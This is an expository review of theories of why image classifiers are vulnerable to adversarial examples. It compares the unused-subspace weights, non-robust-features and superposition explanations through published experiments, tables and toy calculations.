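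*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) offers an explanation, which doesn't require misleading features, for why training would leave a network sensitive in directions that its data hardly use. Training starts from random weights, and each step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a linear combination of training inputs. If the inputs all lie in a linear subspace, so does every change, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. That part has no effect on natural inputs, which lie in the subspace, but an attacker can exploit it by moving an input out of the subspace.

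They prove that the gradient of the output, in the directions the data never use, has a length of at least

√( kℓ / 2md )

with high probability. Here d is the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number that the data leave unused, m the number of hidden neurons and k the number active for the given input. If half the neurons are active and nine tenths of the dimensions are unused, the bound is about 0.47. An output of 1 would then flip after a move of about 2 units if the network stayed roughly linear over that distance, while a typical input with 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 55 on the scale they use.

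A second theorem proves that a small change that flips the answer exists, but it requires far more unused dimensions than hidden neurons. In CIFAR-10, 95 per cent of the variation lies in 216 dimensions, which leaves about 2,850 nearly unused, so the theorem covers networks of about eight hidden neurons. It also requires the subspace to be exactly flat. Two proposed remedies, smaller starting weights and a penalty on large weights during training, each make the network less sensitive in the unused directions.

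Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that leftover starting weights are the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. With the usual losses and long enough training, the direction of the weights converges to a weighted sum of training inputs, and the contribution of the random starting values shrinks to zero. If the data lay in an exactly flat subspace, the weight direction would then have no component outside it. Real training stops earlier, so they accept that the starting values play some part.

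Haldar and colleagues model the data as clusters, each with a single label. Inputs in a cluster vary in only d directions, but the whole cluster is shifted by a random amount in all D dimensions of the input space. A trained network uses that shift as an additional constant, which helps it to recognise the cluster. The weights involved respond to directions in which the cluster's members do not differ, and an attacker exploits these weights. Haldar and colleagues prove, for two-layer networks, that as the gap D − d grows, accuracy on new data does not suffer, but the change needed to fool the network shrinks, towards zero in the case of the maximum norm. They estimate that the gap is large in practice. By their figures, MNIST images have 784 dimensions but vary locally in only 13 to 38, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 but vary locally in only 9 to 32. One testable consequence is that needlessly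 high image resolution should make networks easier to attack.

The shift in this model behaves much like x₂ in the two-feature example. It is unrelated to what people use to tell the classes apart, but it is constant within each cluster, so it predicts the label on both old and new data. Training for accuracy therefore favors using it. Wang, Gao and Qi would call such a feature unnecessary, whereas *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) starts from the fact that such features predict the label.

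## The view that attacks use features the training task rewards

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Andrew Ilyas and five colleagues at MIT, attributes adversarial vulnerability to patterns that people never notice but that help a network classify images, for example by telling cats from dogs. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it, and an attacker can alter the invisible ones with a small change to the input. If this is right, the features that attackers exploit are part of what makes the network accurate.

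### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. In a task with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A useful feature is also robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst possible change δ to every input:

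E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on natural inputs, but an attacker can make the correlation negative.

A noisy version of the earlier two-feature example shows the difference. Let x₁ average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Let x₂ average 0.1 and −0.1 in the same classes, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either feature alone identifies the class 97.7% of the time, and both have a correlation of 0.89 with the label. But if an attacker can change either feature by 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.72 for x₁ and to −0.89 for x₂.

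Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor x₁ over x₂. If the noise is Gaussian and independent, the most accurate rule weights each number by its class mean divided by its variance, which gives the score 4x₁ + 40x₂. The weight on x₂ is ten times as large because x₂ varies over a range one-tenth as wide. Using both numbers raises accuracy from 97.7% to 99.8%, but it reduces the ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier on a typical input from 1 to 0.2. Training for accuracy can therefore make a classifier easy to attack by putting a large weight on a small feature.

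### Training on robust features

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. One was meant to keep only robust features. For each training image x, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then picked another training image at random, adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x, and gave it x's label. Because the starting image was chosen independently of x, any feature that the robust network ignores should be unrelated to the new label.

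They trained a fresh network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with activations from an ordinary network. The table gives accuracies on the original test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
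| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller budget, so the vulnerability does not come from the training method alone. The gain looks much smaller under maximum-norm attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured 42.2% robust accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network had 61.6%. They found that non-robust features had re-emerged in the new network. They suggest that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, so a network trained on the filtered images can still learn the non-robust ones.

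### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own. They trained an ordinary network, chose a target class for each training image, and used PGD to perturb the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled each image with its target class. To a person, the resulting set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on the original test images with the correct labels.

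In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible content of the images in this second version would also label the cats in the test set "deer", and would get nearly every test image wrong.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
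| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on next-class targets gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for 16.2%, where guessing would score about 10%. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the pattern reversed, with 5.8% correct answers and 65.5% next-class answers. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the effect, with 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for next-class targets.

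The perturbations therefore contain information that helps to classify clean photographs. This rules out the simplest version of the idea that attacks exploit directions in which the data never vary. If the perturbations had worked like the always-black pixel that Tanay and colleagues wired into a digit classifier, the new network would have learned a signal that clean images lack and classified them no better than chance.

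Ilyas and colleagues, like Wang, Gao and Qi, think that attacks transfer between networks because the networks share features. To test this, they trained five network designs on the next-class images. Attacks on the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from those images.

### Unneeded by whom?

Wang, Gao and Qi call a feature unneeded if the human oracle doesn't use it, and non-robust features clearly qualify. Under the information measure R, a feature is surplus if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. In the original two-feature example, x₂ is surplus even though it predicts the label perfectly, because x₁ already provides the same information. In the noisy version, x₂ raises accuracy by two percentage points, so it isn't surplus.

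*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which the non-robust features add a great deal to accuracy. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each equal to ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign 51.2% of the time. But the noise largely cancels out in the average of all 10,000, which is centred on 0.03 or −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average has the right sign 99.87% of the time, so together the weak features are more accurate than the strong one. An attacker who may shift every number by 0.06 can move the centre of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which cuts the accuracy to 0.13%. The attacker cannot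 reverse the sign of x₁, because that takes a change of more than 1.

A classifier that uses both kinds of feature must decide what to do when they disagree. Say x₁ is 1 and the weak features point to −1. Without an attacker, this usually means that the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, as it is for 5% of inputs. With an attacker, it can also mean that the label is 1, the strong feature is right, as it is for 95% of inputs, and the weak features have been reversed. The two cases look identical, and the second is 19 times as common. Each point of ordinary accuracy above 95% therefore costs 19 points of robust accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues prove the general bound:

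robust accuracy ≤ 19 × (1 − ordinary accuracy)

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

More data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. They also prove that, for a standard linear classifier and a slightly larger η, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on natural inputs and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% accuracy in both cases.

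This task is a serious problem for the claim that surplus information causes the vulnerability. The minimal sufficient representation here is a single number, the log-odds of the label:

2.94x₁ + 0.06 × (sum of the weak features)

On a typical input, the weak features contribute 18 or −18 to this number, and the strong feature contributes only 2.94. A classifier that uses only this number is right about 99.95% of the time on natural inputs and about 0.6% of the time under attack. It is this vulnerable even though it has no surplus information, and a designer would have to discard information about the label to make it robust.

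Real tasks need not force such a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in some very similar tasks a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though ordinary training does not find it. Experiments are needed to measure how much real networks depend on non-robust features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Networks trained on the relabelled images classified well above chance on all five. They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features.

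| Images | Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides | corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans | corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The corruptions include noise, blur and compression, which occur without an attacker. Adversarial training also makes the data harder to fit, so the missing features may not account for all of the loss of accuracy on clean images. Still, the comparison suggests that a hospital would be better off with the non-robust features if its images always look like the training set, and without them if it expects degraded images. Whether the task requires a feature therefore depends on who defines the task and which inputs they include.

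Even on clean images, non-robust features sometimes mislead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ImageNet network with a robust one of the same design. On 10.0% of the images, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3%, only the robust one was. When fine detail was removed from the images in the 4.3% group, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Some recovery is expected, because the ordinary network had misclassified every image in that group and its score could not fall. Any two imperfect networks also disagree on some images. On these figures, the features that only the ordinary network uses add a net 5.7 percentage points of accuracy, which is why training for accuracy keeps them.

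### Attacks that carry no useful features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In the most important, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed an attack to fool one network and no others. Each step pushes the target network towards the wrong class and ten other networks towards the correct one. The ten have the same design but different random starting weights. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

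| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Retrained network gives the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Retrained network gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool their target network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the label. Adversarial examples of this kind are blind spots of a single network. The PGD column also weakens the original result a little, because the retrained network predicted the next class more often than the correct one. Here the visible features outweighed the non-robust ones. With an ℓ2 attack, the retrained network predicted the correct class more often (33.2%, against 27.3% for the next class).

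Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile features in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a deep network was trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so the memorising caused the weakness.

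He also objects that the definition does not distinguish one dataset from another, because every dataset has non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that takes the same values on all natural data, for example by adding the kind of response that Tanay and colleagues planted in their networks. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too loose, but they note that such a feature could not explain the relabelling results. An attack would reverse only the added part, which is useless, and a network trained on the attacked images would still learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

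Two other comments explain the relabelling results differently. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" start out as cats and half as dogs, so the feature averages 0. After the attack it averages 0.1, and a network can learn from that difference. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target images, compared with 63.3% for the full network and 10% for guessing. After training on the next-class images, it reached only 6.8%. The next-class result is therefore stronger evidence for non-robust features, and some of the accuracy that Mouton and colleagues found with random targets may come from leaked robust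 features.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images that it got wrong. A new network trained on these mislabelled images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's predictions. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that distilling useful features is what they claim happens. They add that distillation alone cannot explain why a network learns nothing useful from Nakkiran's perturbed images, which are also labelled with a trained network's wrong predictions.

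Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks exploit blind spots of a single network. They showed clean and attacked images to four other networks that differed from the target only in their starting weights. If the four networks' outputs hardly changed, the attack probably exploited a blind spot. The table uses their loosest cutoff, a change of less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes.

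| Budget | Robust accuracy of an ordinary network | Successful attacks that look like blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Blind spots account for most of the successful attacks that PGD finds at the smallest budget, 1/255, and almost none at the standard 8/255. However, Nakkiran's attack shows that many blind spots remain at 8/255. The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, cut the blind-spot share at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it left the average ℓ2 change needed to manipulate shared features at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

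### Features that only some training methods reward

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 from networks trained on labels, then trained new networks on them in four ways: with labels, and without labels by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They trained a linear classifier on each network's hidden representation and divided its accuracy by that of the same method on natural images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods.

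Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. That seems right, but the features can still be useful for classification. Training without labels does not specifically reward a faint signal that is useful mainly for predicting labels, so a network trained that way may well discard it. The finding supports the view that whether a feature is surplus depends on the training objective.

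### What each side concedes

Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They accept that overfitting can also cause adversarial examples and that Goh's concern about leakage is valid. They still claim that fixing such defects will not be enough, because a network trained for accuracy will use non-robust features if the data contain them. Nakkiran agrees that ordinary PGD finds useful features, and Goh finds it plausible that these features explain most of the next-class result.

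Proponents of the redundancy view can still claim that attackers exploit features people don't need, but they can no longer assume that the training task doesn't need them either. Engstrom and colleagues allow for causes inside the network, since some designs may be unable to learn a given feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks for the cause in layers that represent more features than they have dimensions.

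## The view that packing too many features into a layer is the cause

A layer of 512 neurons can represent 512 features without any affecting the others if their directions are all at right angles. A network that could use 5,000 features must either drop most of them or let their directions overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition, and they use the term interference for the effect one feature then has on the reading of another. On this view, attackers exploit the interference. The task may need all of the features, but the layer has too few dimensions to keep them separate.

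### How a layer holds more features than dimensions

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. The first feature adds its value to a single number h and the second subtracts its value, so h = a₁ − a₂. As long as the two are never active together, the network can recover a₁ by replacing negative values of h with zero, and a₂ by doing the same to −h. This nonlinear step is essential, since Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. If both features are active at equal strength, h is 0 and neither can be recovered. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are zero on most inputs. Many properties of photographs are sparse. For example, few photographs contain a bicycle or a giraffe.

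In general, the activation vector h is a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each multiplied by the activation aᵢ of its feature. The next layer reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ. If all directions have length 1, the result is

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

The first term is the correct value. The rest is interference. Every other active feature adds its activation times its overlap with j. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

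On natural inputs, the interference is usually small. Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and each is active on 1% of inputs with an average strength of 0.5. A typical input then activates four of them, which raises the target's reading by 0.2. A negative bias in the next layer can cancel this error.

### What an attacker gains from interference

An attacker does not have to respect this sparsity. Suppose that each of the 401 features has its own input, and that the attacker may change the inputs by a total ℓ2 distance of e. Spending the whole budget on the target's own input moves its reading by e. Spreading the budget over the other 400 inputs moves each by e/20, because 400 × (e/20)² = e². Their combined effect on the target is

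400 × 0.1 × e/20 = 2e

which is twice as much, although the attacker never touches the target's own input. With e = 0.5, each of the 400 features rises by only 0.025, while the target's reading rises by 1, as much as if the feature were fully present. The best attack uses all 401 inputs in proportion to their overlaps and moves the reading by √5 · e, or about 2.24e. Under a maximum-norm budget the advantage is far greater. Moving each of the 400 inputs by ε shifts the target by 40ε, compared with ε for the target's own input.

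Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic, with weights in place of overlaps, to explain why small changes add up in a weighted sum. The superposition view also gives a reason for the overlaps. When a network represents n features in m dimensions, the overlaps cannot all be zero if n exceeds m. For directions of length 1, the square of the attacker's best gain (5 in the example) averages at least n/m across the features, however they are arranged. A gain of √5 is therefore what one would expect from about 400 features in 80 dimensions.

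### Evidence from toy networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) provided the first experimental evidence. Its networks compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and are trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If most features are active on most inputs, a network keeps the most important ones at right angles and drops the others. As the features become sparser, it keeps more of them, first in opposite pairs, like a₁ and a₂ above, and then in denser patterns, such as five directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

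Elhage and colleagues attacked these networks with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly on very sparse data because the ReLUs output zero, and so had no gradient, 99% of the time. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition set in, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not have helped, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. The researchers hesitated to say how much of this carries over to real networks, whose vulnerability already had convincing explanations that don't involve superposition.

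*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the company Goodfire, goes further and suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions. They could not set the amount of superposition directly, so they varied sparsity instead, lowering the share of inputs on which a feature is active from 100% to 10%. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features form opposite pairs. The two-feature example suggests why the dip occurs. Raising one feature of a pair pushes the reading of its opposite below zero, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so an attacker cannot use the first feature to fake the second.

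Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the 30 networks were not doing quite the same task. Gorton and Lewis expect this to work against their result, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to an attacker. Their next experiment avoids the problem by keeping the data fixed and changing the training. When half of the loss came from attacked inputs, the networks represented fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity. In a pair of networks they compared in detail, mean interference was about twice as high in the one without adversarial training.

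The adversarially trained networks were also harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would predict, so crowding can't be the only factor. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack a given arrangement of features is vulnerable to. In their toy task, the input lists evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and computes a score for each class from them. The task lets the researchers recompute the correct class after an attack and check that it has not changed.

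Their Proposition 1 gives the ℓ2 attack that does most to raise the score of class t over that of class s:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (wₜ − wₛ)

Here Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₜ and wₛ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In the trained networks, the evidence for each class enters the compressed layer along nearly the same direction the network uses to read it. Under the formula, the attacker should then change the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and wₜ − wₛ.

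An example with three classes and two dimensions, adapted from theirs, shows how this fools a network. Let the directions be (1, 0) for class 1, (0, 1) for class 2 and (0.71, −0.71) for class 3. An input with evidence of 0.4, 1 and 0 for the three classes belongs to class 2, and the network classifies it correctly, with scores of 0.4, 1 and −0.42. Under the formula, making class 1 win means changing the three pieces of evidence in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41. The largest change is to the evidence for class 3, which is neither the correct class nor the target. A change of length 0.3 turns the evidence into 0.55, 0.85 and 0.21. Class 2 still has the most evidence, but classes 1 and 2 now tie with scores of 0.70, and any further change in the same direction makes the network choose class 1.

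With a third dimension, each class could have its own direction. The attacker would then need a change of 0.42 to produce a tie, and that change would also tie the evidence, so the network's answer would change only when the correct answer did. The arrangement of the directions matters as much as the number of dimensions. If class 3 pointed along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it would overlap classes 1 and 2 equally, and changing its evidence would not help an attacker turn one into the other. Low-rank weights force some directions to overlap, but they do not by themselves determine which attack works.

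Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with the attacks that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The two should agree with or without superposition, because for a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. Attacks that do not compute gradients provide a somewhat better test. For 90 classes, the similarity was 0.79 for an attack that estimates the gradient from trial changes and 0.55 for one that searches at random.

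The more important test removed the compression by giving the networks as many dimensions as classes. The networks then learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example at any budget. The researchers also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
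|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100%, probably because robust accuracy also counts as failures the inputs that the network gets wrong without an attack and the changes that alter the correct class. The number of classes cannot explain the fall in robust accuracy, although adding classes makes the task harder and might contribute. Robust accuracy is 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

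These results count against the view that only unneeded features make a network vulnerable. Every number in the input is evidence for some class, so the network has nothing irrelevant to respond to, yet it can still be fooled. The same design limits what the test with no compression can show. Unlike photographs, the inputs contain no irrelevant features and no weak cues that an attacker could reverse, so removing the interference leaves nothing to cause adversarial examples.

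### Why attacks transfer between networks

If the overlaps determine the best attack, two networks with the same overlaps should be vulnerable to the same attack. Stevinson and colleagues prove this for their linear networks (Proposition 2). Rotating all of a network's directions together can make its individual neurons look quite different, but it doesn't change the overlaps or the best attack.

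Elhage and colleagues had suggested that correlations in the data could lead separately trained networks to similar arrangements. Features that are often active together interfere often, so keeping them apart helps the network. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. Classes were active independently in the first kind and in pairs in the second. In the third, they formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together. The table shows how similar the overlaps were between two networks with six classes in two dimensions.

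| Classes in the training data | Similarity of overlaps | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Wang, Gao and Qi, like Ilyas and colleagues, attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to the features the networks share. All the networks in this experiment had the same features to learn, but attacks on independent data hardly ever transferred. For attacks to transfer, the networks also had to arrange those features alike. This might explain why Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network and no other, since they could exploit overlaps that only that network has.

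The arrangement depends on training as well as on the data. Image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10 developed similar overlaps each time, with "cat" close to "dog". When the researchers instead started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100%, but the classes were spaced about evenly and their order varied at random from run to run. If overlaps in the last layer determine how well attacks transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these networks. Checking this would be a good test of the theory outside toy tasks.

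### Superposition in image classifiers

Researchers choose the features in a toy network but have to infer them in a real one, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector by adding up a few directions from a long list. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier, that were adversarially trained with different budgets. For the same number of directions per image, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that those versions have less superposition, because crowded features are harder to separate.

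Gorton and Lewis can think of no other reason for the improvement, but on the redundancy view, a robust network may ignore more of the input, and activations that carry less information are easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activate more features. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. They concede that they have no way to manipulate superposition in a real network, so their ResNet18 experiments change robustness and observe the effect on superposition. Testing the claim that superposition causes vulnerability would require changing superposition and observing the effect on robustness.

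Even the effect of adversarial training on superposition is not consistent. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured it with a count of "effective features". They calculate each feature's share of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder, take the entropy H of those shares in natural units, and define

F = e^H

A hundred features with equal shares count as 100. If one has half the total and the rest is split equally among the other 99, the hundred count as about 20. When F exceeds the number of neurons, the layer must be using superposition.

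If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower F. It did so for small networks and difficult tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes, but on two-class tasks F rose to as much as twice its original value. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. That gain vanished when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity, and has to drop features only if it doesn't. This may be why Gorton and Lewis saw signs of a reduction on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

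The finding shows that fewer features do not always mean more robustness. It is weaker evidence against the idea that interference is harmful, because F measures how evenly activation is spread over features, not how much their directions overlap. A wide layer might have more features but less interference. F also depends on the autoencoder's settings, so comparisons mean little unless the settings are the same.

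Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by studying the last layer, where each class score is a projection onto a known direction. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the k class scores. For each successful attack, they compared two quantities across the classes. The first was the overlap between a class's direction and the target class's direction minus the original class's direction. The second was the effect of the pixel changes on that class's score, estimated from gradients. They excluded the original and target classes, for which the two would have matched in any case. The table shows the correlation between the two quantities for CIFAR-10, along with accuracy on clean images and under PGD at a maximum-norm budget of 2/255.

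| Dimensions for 10 classes | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As predicted, the correlations fall as the layer widens, including on three other image datasets and in two other network designs. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they fall from 0.61 to 0.34. In a narrow last layer, an attack that turns a truck into a car also raises the score for "ship" and lowers the score for "horse", because the directions for those classes overlap with the ones the attack uses. Part of this effect is unavoidable, because when only two dimensions feed ten scores, no attack can move one score without moving most of the others in a fixed pattern.

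However, the correlation describes the form of an attack, while the last column shows how often attacks succeed. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy under attack by just 2.3 percentage points. Among the images each network originally classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 80% at two dimensions and 85% at ten. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that the vulnerability is not a general effect of low capacity, because accuracy on images with ordinary noise and blur improved with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%. But giving the classes enough room in the last layer did almost nothing to stop attacks. Features may still be crowded in earlier layers, which this experiment did not change, or the attacks may exploit something else.

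A network can crowd its features even when it has plenty of neurons. In a related experiment without a narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training includes, in a transformer whose representation has 384 dimensions. With weak decay, 29 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the representation, and the correlation was 0.14. With the strongest decay, only six dimensions held that much, and the correlation was 0.79. The correlation rose most sharply, from 0.40 to 0.68, when that number of dimensions fell from ten to nine, just below the number of classes.

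They warn that weight decay may create vulnerabilities. Melamed and colleagues recommend weight decay because it makes a network less sensitive in directions in which the data do not vary. Both could be right, since weight decay might reduce one weakness and increase another. The correlations do not show which effect is larger. Comparing robust accuracy at each level of weight decay would be more informative.

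### Fewer features or more room

The redundancy view and the superposition view seem to imply opposite remedies. The layer should carry less information if the problem is a surplus of it, whereas the features need more room if the problem is crowding. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* also attributes the vulnerability to compression, though mainly because compression discards features that would have made the network harder to fool.

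The two views are partly compatible, because dropping unneeded features also frees dimensions. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, shows this in a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2 to make the 70 easy for an attacker to overwhelm, like the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tried. At two of those levels, ordinary training kept all 100, so adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension from 5 to 1.5, and superposition fell too.

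The perfect match is largely due to the numbers Elimadi chose. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1 or more, while the small features never exceed 0.2, so no network could have reconstructed them reliably under attack. The task was also to reconstruct the input, so there was no label to make any feature more useful than another. Still, the experiment shows one way a single change could satisfy both views.

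The bound on the attacker's gain shows where the views differ. For n features in m dimensions, the typical gain is at least √(n/m) when n is larger than m, and it can be as low as 1 when n and m are equal. The table starts from a layer that represents 400 features in 100 dimensions, of which the task needs only 25 features.

| Change to the layer | Features | Dimensions | Lowest typical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
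| none | 400 | 100 | 2 |
| drop 300 unneeded features | 100 | 100 | 1 |
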